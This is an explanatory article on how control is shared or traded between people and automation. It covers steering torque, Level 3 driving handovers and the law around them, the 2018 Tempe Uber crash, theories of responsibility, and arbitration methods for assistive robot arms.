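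The researchers had predicted that the driver's and the automation's torques would oppose each other less under shared control, but found no evidence of a difference. Drivers who experienced more of this conflict rated the car lower on understanding their intentions, although it followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to individual drivers. People evidently judge how well a machine understands them partly by how strongly it opposes their input.

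George and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the participants were few, young and mostly from one university community. They also chose simple versions of both modes, without the warnings that a commercial system would give when handing over control.

### Drivers who fight the wheel or rely on it

Opposing torques are unpleasant as well as tiring. In a 2017 study of cars on the market, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, and discomfort was one explanation. Software can try to predict when the driver intends to change lanes, but some predictions will be wrong. Drivers who find the pull annoying may switch off the assistance, as some fighter pilots did with their ground warnings.

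Traded control can be annoying too. On a test track in 2022, Petermeijer and others used the same automation to guide a car closely past a parked one. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Under shared control, they corrected its path without losing its help, though they felt the wheel resist. The drivers preferred shared control, at least in this situation.

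De Winter's strongest evidence concerns emergencies. Bhardwaj, Lu and others (2020) programmed a simulated car to swerve around a pedestrian or, as a deliberate fault, to steer into oncoming traffic. From their results, de Winter estimates that if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of 1,000 emergencies and wrongly in the rest, there would be 10 collisions with the automation in sole control, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Sharing control reduced the harm from faults, but it also let drivers spoil correct manoeuvres, which were far more common in this estimate.

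Abbink answers that emergency systems do what people are too slow to do, so they are not relevant to the dispute about everyday steering. De Winter accuses him of excluding the counterexample. A car could in principle share the steering in ordinary traffic and take it over for an emergency swerve, but engineers would then have to decide when the driver may still overrule the car.

Drivers may also come to rely on the guidance. Abbink expects continuous contact with the wheel to keep them attentive and preserve their skills. However, research on learning movements has found that physically guiding people does not help them learn and may hinder them. De Winter notes that a driver who follows the guidance closely may feel almost no force, and so may not notice whether the guidance is on. Volvo's system adds status lights and warns drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Abbink and colleagues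 acknowledged in 2011 that there was little evidence about long-term use. In the 2022 debate, Petermeijer still found little evidence that shared control keeps drivers mentally engaged, and suggested that after long use their minds could wander even with their hands on the wheel.

### Responsibility for a path that both shaped

When the wheel settles at 15 degrees, the car follows a path that neither the driver nor the automation was steering for. Suppose it hits a motorcyclist it would have missed at 20 degrees. The driver was turning the right way, but the automation limited her turn. Under partial automation, the driver must supervise constantly and remains legally responsible. She had the authority to push harder, and probably the strength, because the motor's torque was limited. Whether she had the ability that the consistency rule requires depends on whether she had time to notice that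 the wheel had stopped short.

Abbink thinks drivers should share control with the automation, keeping their hands on the wheel and feeling what it is doing, as long as the law holds them responsible for its failures. Once manufacturers can accept responsibility while the automation is on, he would have the driver and the car trade control instead.

George and colleagues asked drivers after each trial how responsible they had felt. The data did not support either of their predictions, that drivers would feel more responsible if they intervened more often or if they took the car further from the automation's path. In written answers, one participant reported feeling less responsible when physically disengaged under traded control, and another when shared control seemed to force certain moves. Drivers who hold the wheel may therefore be legally responsible without feeling responsible.

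Investigators would learn more from a recording of both torques than from the angle of the wheel, because it would show that the driver in the example was pulling away from the motorcyclist while the motor pulled the other way. They would still have to decide how to divide the blame, since a driver may pull weakly because she is careless or because the system has been right many times before.

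## Cars that hand the driving back

A driver who shares the steering with a car must keep holding the wheel. Under conditional automation, the car does all the driving within stated limits, such as on a motorway below a certain speed, and the driver may look away from the road. When the car nears one of those limits, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver resume driving.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Level 3 is conditional automation. At Level 4, the car drives itself within its limits without depending on a person to take over.

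A Level 3 car and its driver trade control, as two pilots do, but the driver may be watching a film when the car has to hand over. Unlike the software that rescues fighter pilots, the car may have to return control while there is still danger ahead.

### From the demand to a standstill

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the requirements for approving such cars. Its original version limited them to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130. The cars may drive themselves only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

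The driver may look away but must stay awake. The car must find at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver and, if there is no response after 15 seconds, must issue a transition demand. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

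Other demands arise from the road or from faults in the car. The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as reaching the motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen from a lorry. For an unplanned event or a fault, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. For a planned event, it must issue it early enough that the car can stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond.

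The table shows what happens if the driver does nothing. The distances are for a car that stays at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) for the first ten seconds, then brakes steadily at 4 metres per second squared, normally the upper limit for this manoeuvre.

| Time since the demand | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a signal, adds a sound or vibration, and stops any film on its screens | 0 m |
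| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration or another signal the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

The last distance adds the braking distance to the 361 metres:

36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

A car approaching its exit at full speed would therefore have to issue the demand more than half a kilometre before it. At 60 km/h, the distance would be about 200 metres.

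The car normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over, but it may reach a hazard sooner. At full speed, it would reach a fallen load 200 metres ahead in about five and a half seconds. The car must therefore keep driving while it waits for the driver, and brake or swerve by itself in an emergency. After a severe failure, it may begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately.

In that manoeuvre, the car stops in the safest place it can reach. If it can change lanes by itself, this may be the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane, which is risky on a motorway but less risky than driving on with nobody in control.

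The driver can take over at any time, for example by steering firmly enough to override the car. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand to take over, the system must confirm that the driver is paying attention before it switches off, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This is a stricter test than that of the HAVEit vehicles, which checked for hands and force on the controls. The driver keeps nearly all the change authority, because the car can request a handover but normally cannot stop driving until the driver accepts or it has brought itself to a standstill.

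### Touching the wheel and driving well

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover time, usually the time between a demand or a critical event and the driver's first action. The average was a little under three seconds, though averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to sounds and vibrations than to a visual signal alone. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a task that occupied their eyes.

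How quickly a driver responds to a warning to take back control can be a misleading measure of safety, because hurried drivers may brake or swerve before they have looked around properly. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally drove worse afterwards.

Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car covers between 1.3 and 1.4 kilometres in that time. Slightly unsteady steering is not necessarily dangerous, but the result suggests that many drivers will still be adjusting well after the car has recorded a successful handover.

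Drivers also vary a great deal in how long they take to resume control when nothing urgent is happening. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take over in their own time, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds. Some of the delay may be sensible caution, since they faced no hazard. A regulator choosing a warning time still has to consider the slowest drivers as well as the average.

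Taking the steering back is also weak evidence that a driver has understood the danger. In the traded-control mode of George and colleagues' overtaking experiment, drivers could take it back with a light push on the wheel.

Most of these studies used simulators, where nobody can be hurt and participants usually suspect that something will happen. Owners who have used a system for months may be better practised at taking back control, or they may be more absorbed in a film.

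### On sale, then withdrawn

In December 2021, Mercedes-Benz became the first maker to have a car approved under the UN rules. It sold its system, Drive Pilot, in Germany from May 2022, according to *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, an article on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz. Drive Pilot first worked at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic, and later at up to 95 km/h. An American version worked at up to 40 miles per hour, on approved motorways in daylight and suitable weather.

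BMW offered its Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 until mid-2026. It worked only on approved stretches of German motorway, in slow traffic and at up to 60 km/h (Auto.cz, *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*).

By late 2026, both companies had dropped these systems from their updated flagship models. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class and EQS, citing weak demand and high production costs. BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar explanation from BMW's head of development, Joachim Post. BMW's system cost about €6,000, while its Level 2 motorway assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h if they keep watching the road.

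Level 3 is expensive partly because the driver may not be ready to take over. BMW had to add sensors and duplicate the brakes, steering and power supplies so that a single fault would not leave the car out of control.

A third company, Stellantis, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready for use but never sold it. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技, repeats earlier reports that the company had shelved the project over costs, technical challenges and uncertain demand.

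The withdrawals may be temporary. HT Auto's *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech* reports that Mercedes plans to skip Level 3 and eventually pursue Level 4. According to Auto.cz, however, the company is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, with no launch date. BMW is also still developing Level 3 and expects China to lead the way.

For now, the carmakers are selling advanced Level 2 systems instead. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes an "unsafe valley" between Levels 2 and 3, using Tesla's Autopilot as an example. A system in this valley does enough of the driving to make it hard for drivers to stay attentive, but still depends on their attention. The newest Level 2 systems also work on city streets, so they help in far more places than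 Drive Pilot did, but the driver remains responsible everywhere.

### Before, during and after the demand

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal position, the "user-in-charge", for the person in a Level 3 car. A user-in-charge is someone in a vehicle with an authorised self-driving feature switched on, who is in a position to control it but is not doing so.

Before a transition demand, the user-in-charge does not commit an offence through the way the vehicle drives, so if the car speeds, the user is not guilty of speeding. For other purposes, the law still treats the user as the driver. The user can still be guilty of drink-driving, driving without a licence, or leaving the car illegally parked. The user also loses protection for the way the vehicle drives if they have deliberately interfered with the equipment to make the feature work where the government has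 not authorised it.

This protection continues during the transition period, and the car must still drive safely and legally. The Act requires the period to be long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it, but doesn't specify a number of seconds. It also requires that anyone who might legally be the user, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand to take control.

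A user who takes control becomes the driver but can still be protected from the consequences of something the car did beforehand. Suppose the car moves too close to a lorry and the user takes over a second before the collision. The user would be protected unless their own driving after the takeover also contributed to the collision and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". That wording may allow a court to consider how little time the user had.

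After the transition period, the protection ends even if the user has not touched the wheel. The main exception is that the user is not liable for the result if the car breaches the requirement to deal safely with a user who does not respond. A user could therefore be liable if the car stopped as designed in a place where stopping was an offence, but not if it failed to stop and hit the vehicle in front.

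The user must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. To rely on the exception, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the exception does not apply. A few seconds can decide the case, so the record of events will matter a lot. The UN regulation requires a device that stores the interactions between the driver and the system.

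A company that the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity becomes responsible for the car's ability to drive safely and legally. This settles in advance who is responsible for the automation, so a court does not have to decide afterwards. The government can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation if the car breaks traffic law.

Responsibility passes from the company to the user at a clear moment, but the takeover studies suggest that attention returns gradually. Someone who grips the wheel after nine seconds is legally the driver, although they may need another half-minute to drive as steadily as usual. The consistency rule would favour a longer handover period, or a more lenient standard for the first moments of driving.

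These protections do not yet apply, because the sections on the user-in-charge were not in force in June 2026. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, according to its article *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Parliament must also approve the safety principles for judging the cars, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The government's list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), still had no entries in May 2026.

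Germany, where Mercedes and BMW sold their systems, changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn away from the traffic while the automation drives. The driver must stay alert enough to resume driving without undue delay when the system requests it. The driver must also resume if obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. A British user-in-charge would have no duty to notice such circumstances before the system demanded a takeover.

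German law also still treats the person who switched on the automation as the driver. This matters mainly for deciding fault, because the vehicle's keeper must generally compensate an injured person regardless of fault. Britain has a comparable rule for self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays first.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking down at a television programme playing on her phone.

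The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path properly. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

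The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. An alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

Investigators thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the immediate cause. They also criticised Uber's assessment of risk, its supervision of safety drivers and its lack of measures against the complacency that develops when people monitor automation. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months before the collision.

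Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

A user-in-charge under the British Act could lawfully have looked away, and the company would have had to make the car stop safely without her. Vasquez, however, had to supervise continuously and decide for herself when to take over, so the danger was that nothing would prompt her to do so.

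London's robotaxis also have a safety driver. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers there in September 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which legally need a human driver. Britain has a separate permit route for driverless services, but the companies did not use it.

This arrangement may also affect compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, insurers must pay for accidents caused by a car that is driving itself and does not need monitoring. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold, argues that the safety driver's duty to monitor appears to exclude this liability. An injured pedestrian might then have to show that somebody was at fault, most obviously the safety driver.

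### Blaming the nearest person

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

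The Tempe case fits this description in part. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged, although Uber's engineers and managers had made the decisions about braking and staffing. But she had also neglected the one task she was there to perform. The concept can help identify people who may be carrying too much blame, but not how much they deserve.

Elish's cases also do not show how often this happens. In experiments by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), people who read about crashes in which the driver and the car both made mistakes blamed the driver more. In 2022, Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the person had. Both results can be true, since people may judge a machine harshly when it fails by itself and still expect a driver who can correct it to do so.

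### When nobody seems to be responsible

Andreas Matthias worried about the opposite outcome in 2004. We usually hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control its behavior. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias argued that neither would then have enough control to be fairly held responsible for its actions, leaving a "responsibility gap".

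One reply is that makers who choose to release an unpredictable machine can be responsible for taking that risk, even if they could not foresee the particular accident. The law can also assign liability without fault, as when an insurer must pay. But a bereaved family can be compensated without learning who acted wrongly, and without anyone having to explain the decision. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci therefore divided the problem into several gaps, including gaps in blame, in the duty to explain and in the duty to prevent harm.

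Tempe is weak evidence for Matthias's argument because the most important failures were foreseeable. Pedestrians often cross roads away from marked crossings, and Uber's engineers had chosen to delay braking. Several people contributed to the accident, which made the blame difficult to divide, but that does not mean nobody had enough control to be blamed.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

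Some philosophers ask what control people need to remain responsible while a machine acts. Campaigners and diplomats began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. Calvert (2025) tries to turn these conditions into practical guidance in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*.

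The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A person in the road is a reason to brake, so a car that detects her but does not brake in time fails this condition, regardless of who is sitting in it. The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. In the Tempe case, tracing applies to the people who designed and staffed the test programme as well as to the safety driver.

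Tracking is difficult because people's reasons conflict. A driver who is late wants to go faster, while the government wants the car to obey the speed limit. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arranged such reasons on a scale, from those close to the action, such as the driver's intentions, to more distant ones, such as society's values. The scale helps designers see whose reasons are involved, but they still have to decide which should prevail.

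Tracing can be too easy to satisfy. A company might train a safety driver thoroughly, explain every limitation of the car and have the driver sign to accept responsibility. The driver would understand the system but could still lack the time to prevent a collision, and might be in the position that Elish described. The driver therefore also needs enough ability to act, or authority over how the company uses the car.

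Critics also find both conditions too abstract to guide engineers, and Calvert accepts much of this criticism. He describes an earlier method he helped develop for automated driving, which scores how far each person can exert meaningful control. A score is easier to use than a philosophical condition, but it depends on describing each person's role correctly. Calvert labels Level 3 "supervised autonomy", although its users do not have to supervise. An assessor who relied on that label could blame a driver for not watching the road when the law allowed her to look away.

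## Assistive robot arms that infer what the user wants

A robot arm that helps someone pick up a cup has to infer which cup the person wants, because no sensor can detect that directly. A car, by contrast, can brake when its sensors detect a pedestrian.

Some people with limited movement steer a robot arm with a joystick to pick up a drink or a plate. The arm's hand can move in three directions and turn about three axes, but a joystick moves in only two or three. The user therefore has to keep switching modes, so that the same push of the stick first moves the hand, then tilts it. This is tedious, and some objects stay out of reach. Engineers have tried to make steering easier by letting software do part of it. They call this shared autonomy, a form of shared control in which the machine also has to work out the person's goal.

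### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many existing designs follow a single rule:

final command = (1 − a) × user's command + a × robot's command

The weight a ranges from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the robot does. Choosing a is called arbitration. Some designs keep a constant, such as those that always push the hand gently away from obstacles. Others switch a from 0 to 1 when the hand is close to an object, so the robot completes the grasp. The rule therefore covers traded control as well as shared control. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that a should rise with the robot's confidence in its estimate of the goal.

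Suppose there are two cups on a table, one on the left and one on the right, and at the start the user is equally likely to want either. The user then moves the joystick in a way that is four times as likely if they want the left cup. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the new probability of the left cup:

(0.5 × 4) ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8

If p is the probability of the likelier cup, a designer might set the weight like this:

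a = (p − 0.5) ÷ 0.5

The weight is 0 when the cups are equally likely and 1 when the robot is certain. When one cup has a probability of 80 per cent, the weight is 0.6, so the robot supplies 60 per cent of the command. If the user steers the hand left at 2 centimetres per second and the robot's best route to the left cup requires 6, the hand moves left at 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 centimetres per second, so the user only needs to push roughly in the right direction.

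Designers can also measure confidence by distance, assuming that the nearer the hand is to an object, the more likely the user is to want it. The robot then gives no help until the hand is fairly close. *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019) mentions another option, which is to let the weight depend on how far the two commands differ. But a large difference may mean either that the user is struggling to steer and needs more help, or that the robot has picked the wrong cup and should help less.

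### Where the probabilities come from

To calculate that a movement is "four times as likely" for one cup, the software needs a model of how people steer. Dragan and Srinivasa assumed that people choose fairly efficient routes but make errors, so the probability of a route falls exponentially as the quantity they want to minimize rises. In the simplest version, that quantity is the length of the route. For each object, the software adds the distance the hand has already travelled to the shortest distance remaining, and compares the total with the shortest route from the start.

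Suppose both cups were 50 centimetres from the starting point. The user has moved the hand 20 centimetres, and it is now 32 centimetres from the left cup and 38 from the right. The whole route would be 52 centimetres to the left cup, a detour of 2, or 58 to the right cup, a detour of 8. If the model halves the likelihood of a route for every 3 centimetres of detour, the extra 6 centimetres make this movement a quarter as likely if the user wants the right cup as if they want the left, which is the ratio in the example.

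A cruder method is to assume that the user wants the nearest object. Dragan and Srinivasa applied both methods to recordings of people reaching for the farther of two objects. The route-based method identified the correct object for much more of each movement. In one recording, the nearest-object method identified it only at the very end. Using the farther object as the target put the nearest-object method at a disadvantage, but they estimated that it would have done worse even without this.

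If one cup stands directly behind another, a straight path to the front cup is also the best path to the back one, so the route-based method can't tell which cup the user wants until the hand reaches the front one. If the hand then strays slightly from the line, the method favours the back cup. Some people in the study also moved one joint at a time, which the method treats as a detour because it assumes short routes.

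The robot's own movements can also mislead it. As it steers the hand towards the left cup, the hand's path looks more and more like that of somebody who wants the left cup. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoided this feedback by counting only the user's joystick commands as evidence of what the user wants.

### When the robot has picked the wrong cup

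Suppose the user in the example really wants the right cup and moved left only to get around a vase. The robot puts the left cup at 80 per cent and supplies 60 per cent of the command. The user now pushes right at 6 centimetres per second while the robot steers left at 6:

0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.2

The hand keeps moving left at 1.2 centimetres per second, although the user is pushing firmly to the right. But the push is also evidence of which cup the user wants. If the push is four times as likely when the user wants the right cup as when they want the left, it cancels the evidence from the earlier movement, and the cups are equally likely again. The robot's weight drops to 0, and the user has full control. One more such push makes the right cup 80 per cent likely, and the robot begins to help.

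An error is harder to undo once the robot has collected more evidence for it. After three movements that each favoured the left cup by four to one, the odds are 64 to 1, the probability is over 98 per cent and the weight is 0.97. The user then has to make three equally clear movements to the right to get back to even odds, and until then the robot mostly steers the hand. A driver sharing a steering wheel can override the system by pushing harder, but a joystick command has a maximum, and at this weight even the maximum has little effect.

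Capping the weight a is one simple protection. If a can never exceed 0.4, a user who pushes right at 6 centimetres per second still moves the hand right at 1.2 centimetres per second, even when the robot assigns probability 1 to the left cup. However, the user has to keep working even when the robot has picked the correct cup.

The hand can also stop when the user and the robot command equal and opposite motions, because the two cancel if each has a weight of 0.5. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the user can always get it moving again with a different command, except in two contrived cases. In one, the robot opposes every command with the weight needed to cancel it. In the other, the robot has full control and stays still whatever the user does.

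Their user study tested how much a wrong estimate matters. Eight students guided a robot to grasp one of two objects. They steered it by moving their own bodies, which a camera system tracked, rather than by using a joystick. In the timid mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but levelled off before it had full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took charge as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers made the robot right by telling it which object the student was supposed to grasp, and wrong by having it assume the nearer object when the target was the farther one. They also made some tasks hard by putting the target at the limit of the tracking system's reach.

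Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and about 30 seconds longer when the robot was wrong than when it was right. Students were faster in the timid mode when the robot was wrong. When it was right, every student was faster in the aggressive mode on hard tasks, and the two modes took about the same time on easy ones.

Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases. At that rate, the time saved by 84 correct takeovers equals the time lost to 16 wrong ones, so a wrong takeover loses about five times as much time as a correct one saves. The 16 per cent figure is rough because it comes from eight students doing an even mix of easy and hard tasks. It also depends on how quickly people can correct the robot, and someone with limited movement would probably take longer than a student.

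The students usually noticed a wrong takeover quickly and pushed back, which lowered the robot's confidence and returned control to them. A correct takeover was harder to notice. Some students in the aggressive mode followed the robot's movements and thought the robot was matching theirs.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Under the blending rule, a robot gives no help when it can't infer which of two cups the user wants, even though some movements would be useful for either one. If both cups are at the back of the table, the hand has to move forward to reach either.

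Javdani and colleagues designed a method that uses the probabilities of all the possible goals instead of first settling on one. For each movement the robot could make, the software calculates a penalty for the rest of the task under each goal. It then averages these penalties, weighted by the goals' probabilities, and chooses the movement with the lowest average.

The table shows this applied to two cups 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, one 15 centimetres to the left and the other 15 centimetres to the right. The cost is the distance remaining after a 10-centimetre movement.

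| Movement | Left to go, left cup | Left to go, right cup | Average at 50:50 | Average at 80:20 for the left cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the left cup | 32.7 cm | 35.8 cm | 34.3 cm | 33.3 cm |
| Straight ahead | 33.5 cm | 33.5 cm | 33.5 cm | 33.5 cm |
| Towards the right cup | 35.8 cm | 32.7 cm | 34.3 cm | 35.2 cm |

When both cups are equally likely to be the goal, the best of the three movements is straight ahead, so the robot can help without knowing which cup the user wants. When the odds are 80:20 in favour of the left cup, the best movement is towards that cup. Before the goal is clear, the user only has to choose between the cups, not steer the hand all the way to them.

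The actual system used a somewhat different cost function and also penalised the robot for departing from the user's command. A full solution would take into account what the user's future commands might reveal about the goal, which is generally too much to compute. The researchers therefore made the software plan as if it would learn the goal immediately after the next movement, an approximation called hindsight optimization. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. The researchers thought this suited the task, because the joystick keeps supplying information anyway and people would probably be frustrated if the robot kept testing them.

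A study compared this method with blending in ten people who had experience in robotics but had never used either system. Each person used two joysticks to steer a robot arm and pick up a canteen, a block and a glass, once each with each method. Half started with blending. People finished faster and made smaller joystick inputs with the new method, and both differences were statistically significant.

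The comparison does not show how much considering several goals at once helped. The blending system measured confidence by distance, so it gave no help at the starting position, while the new method helped from the start. A blending system that used probabilities might have helped sooner, but it still would have given no help when the goals were equally likely.

### Faster, but less in control

The researchers expected people to prefer the faster method, but people leaned towards blending. On a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), with 4 as neutral, the average preference was 2.9. People also gave blending a higher average rating for whether they would like to use it, 4.9 against 4.1 out of 7. Neither difference was statistically significant, so with only ten people both could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the predicted preference.

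People recognised that the new method was faster, but they felt more in control with blending. One said that after some practice they could do things a little faster, but still did not like "feeling it has a mind of its own". The methods differed less in ratings of whether the robot did what people wanted, so some people evidently got the movement they wanted without feeling that they had made it.

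People also used the new method in different ways. One user who liked it let the robot do most of the work and used the joystick only to correct its choice of object. Another, who preferred blending, often pushed against the robot. The researchers calculated that even if the robot had known the right object, this user would still have opposed it at times, because it was taking a route the user did not want. Even so, this user was faster with the new method.

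Earlier studies disagreed about how much control people prefer to keep. In a simulated task with complicated obstacles, Erkang You and Kris Hauser found that people preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do everything. Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues found that people with spinal cord injuries preferred to control an assistive robot manually when grasping objects. Dragan and Srinivasa thought the difficulty of the task explained the difference. They argued that people accept help when it saves a lot of time but that many would rather steer when it saves little, and in Kim's study the manual and automatic modes took about the same time. In Dragan and Srinivasa's own study, opinions were divided on easy tasks, and some students chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control.

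This explanation fits Javdani's results less well, since people noticed the gain in speed and still tended to prefer the slower method. The gain may have been too small to matter to them. They had also only just learned to use the faster method, which may have put them off, and some said they might come to prefer it with practice. People may also judge a robot partly by whether they can predict it. Dragan and Srinivasa's students commented that they welcomed help when they could see that the robot had understood what they wanted.

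Kim's participants matter most here because the other participants were mostly students or roboticists, who could pick up the cup themselves. For people who depend on the arm every day, saving effort may matter more, but so may doing things for themselves. A study of ten roboticists can't show which of the two matters more to them.

In a later article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user. A single fixed level of help is therefore unlikely to suit everybody. The simplest way to adapt the help is to let users cap the weight given to the robot's input and change the cap when they are tired.

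### Switching in place of blending

Blending requires the user to keep giving commands, which is tiring over a long task. The alternative is to trade control, so that the robot works by itself until the person takes over. Designers then have to decide when a switch is worthwhile. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) proposes Flip-Team, a general method for machines that only one party controls at a time. It was not designed specifically for robot arms.

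An ordinary model of a moving machine tracks its state, such as position and speed. Flip-Team adds to that state whether the person or the machine is in control. At each step, each party either does nothing or acts to switch control. When the person is in control, control passes to the machine only if both act. When the machine is in control, control passes to the person for certain if both act, and with probability p if only the person acts.

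Every attempt to switch has a cost, h for the person and m for the machine. The person's cost represents, for example, the effort of turning attention back to the task. Both parties try to minimise the same total, the switching costs plus a cost that depends on how well the task is going.

Suppose the machine is in control, and let G be the extra cost of finishing the task with the machine in control instead of the person. There are three options, and their costs, relative to a person who already has control, are:

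- leave the machine in control: G
- the person overrides alone: h + (1 − p) × G
- both agree to a handover: h + m

Trying to override the machine costs h whether or not the attempt succeeds. With probability 1 − p it fails, so the machine stays in control and the extra cost G remains. The table uses Banik and Hovakimyan's values of 0.3 for h and 0.2 for m, with p set to 0.7.

| G | Leave the machine in control | Override alone | Agreed handover | Cheapest |
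|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Leave it |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Override |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.50 | Handover |

Overriding is cheaper than leaving the machine in control when G is more than h ÷ p, which is about 0.43 here. It is cheaper than an agreed handover when G is less than m ÷ (1 − p), about 0.67. Some value of G can satisfy both conditions only if p is large enough:

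p ≥ h ÷ (h + m) = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

If p is below this threshold, the person never benefits from overriding alone. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that a system should then alert the operator or make it easier to take over. If p stays above the threshold, they suspect the operator may be intervening too often, though an operator may also intervene often because the machine is performing badly.

Similarly, if the person is in control, handing over to the machine is worthwhile only if the machine would do better by at least h + m, or 0.5. Small advantages on either side therefore do not cause a switch, which keeps control from passing back and forth.

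The published rule appears to miss one case. When p is 0.3 and G is 0.8, the loss is 0.80 if the machine stays in control, 0.86 if the person overrides it and 0.50 if the two agree on a handover. They should therefore agree on a handover, since neither can reduce the loss by acting alone. The rule compares only the first two options, so it leaves the machine in control until G reaches h ÷ p, which is 1 here. This omission is worth correcting because the people least likely to override are the ones who most need the machine to offer a handover.

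The meaning of p is also not quite clear. *Principled Authority Switching* describes it as the person's inclination to override, which depends on things like trust and workload. The companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), uses the same equations but describes p as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which may be low because the interface is slow. The two meanings call for different remedies, since an alert may help an inattentive operator but won't help an attentive one whose button responds too late.

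### Three seconds of simulated flight

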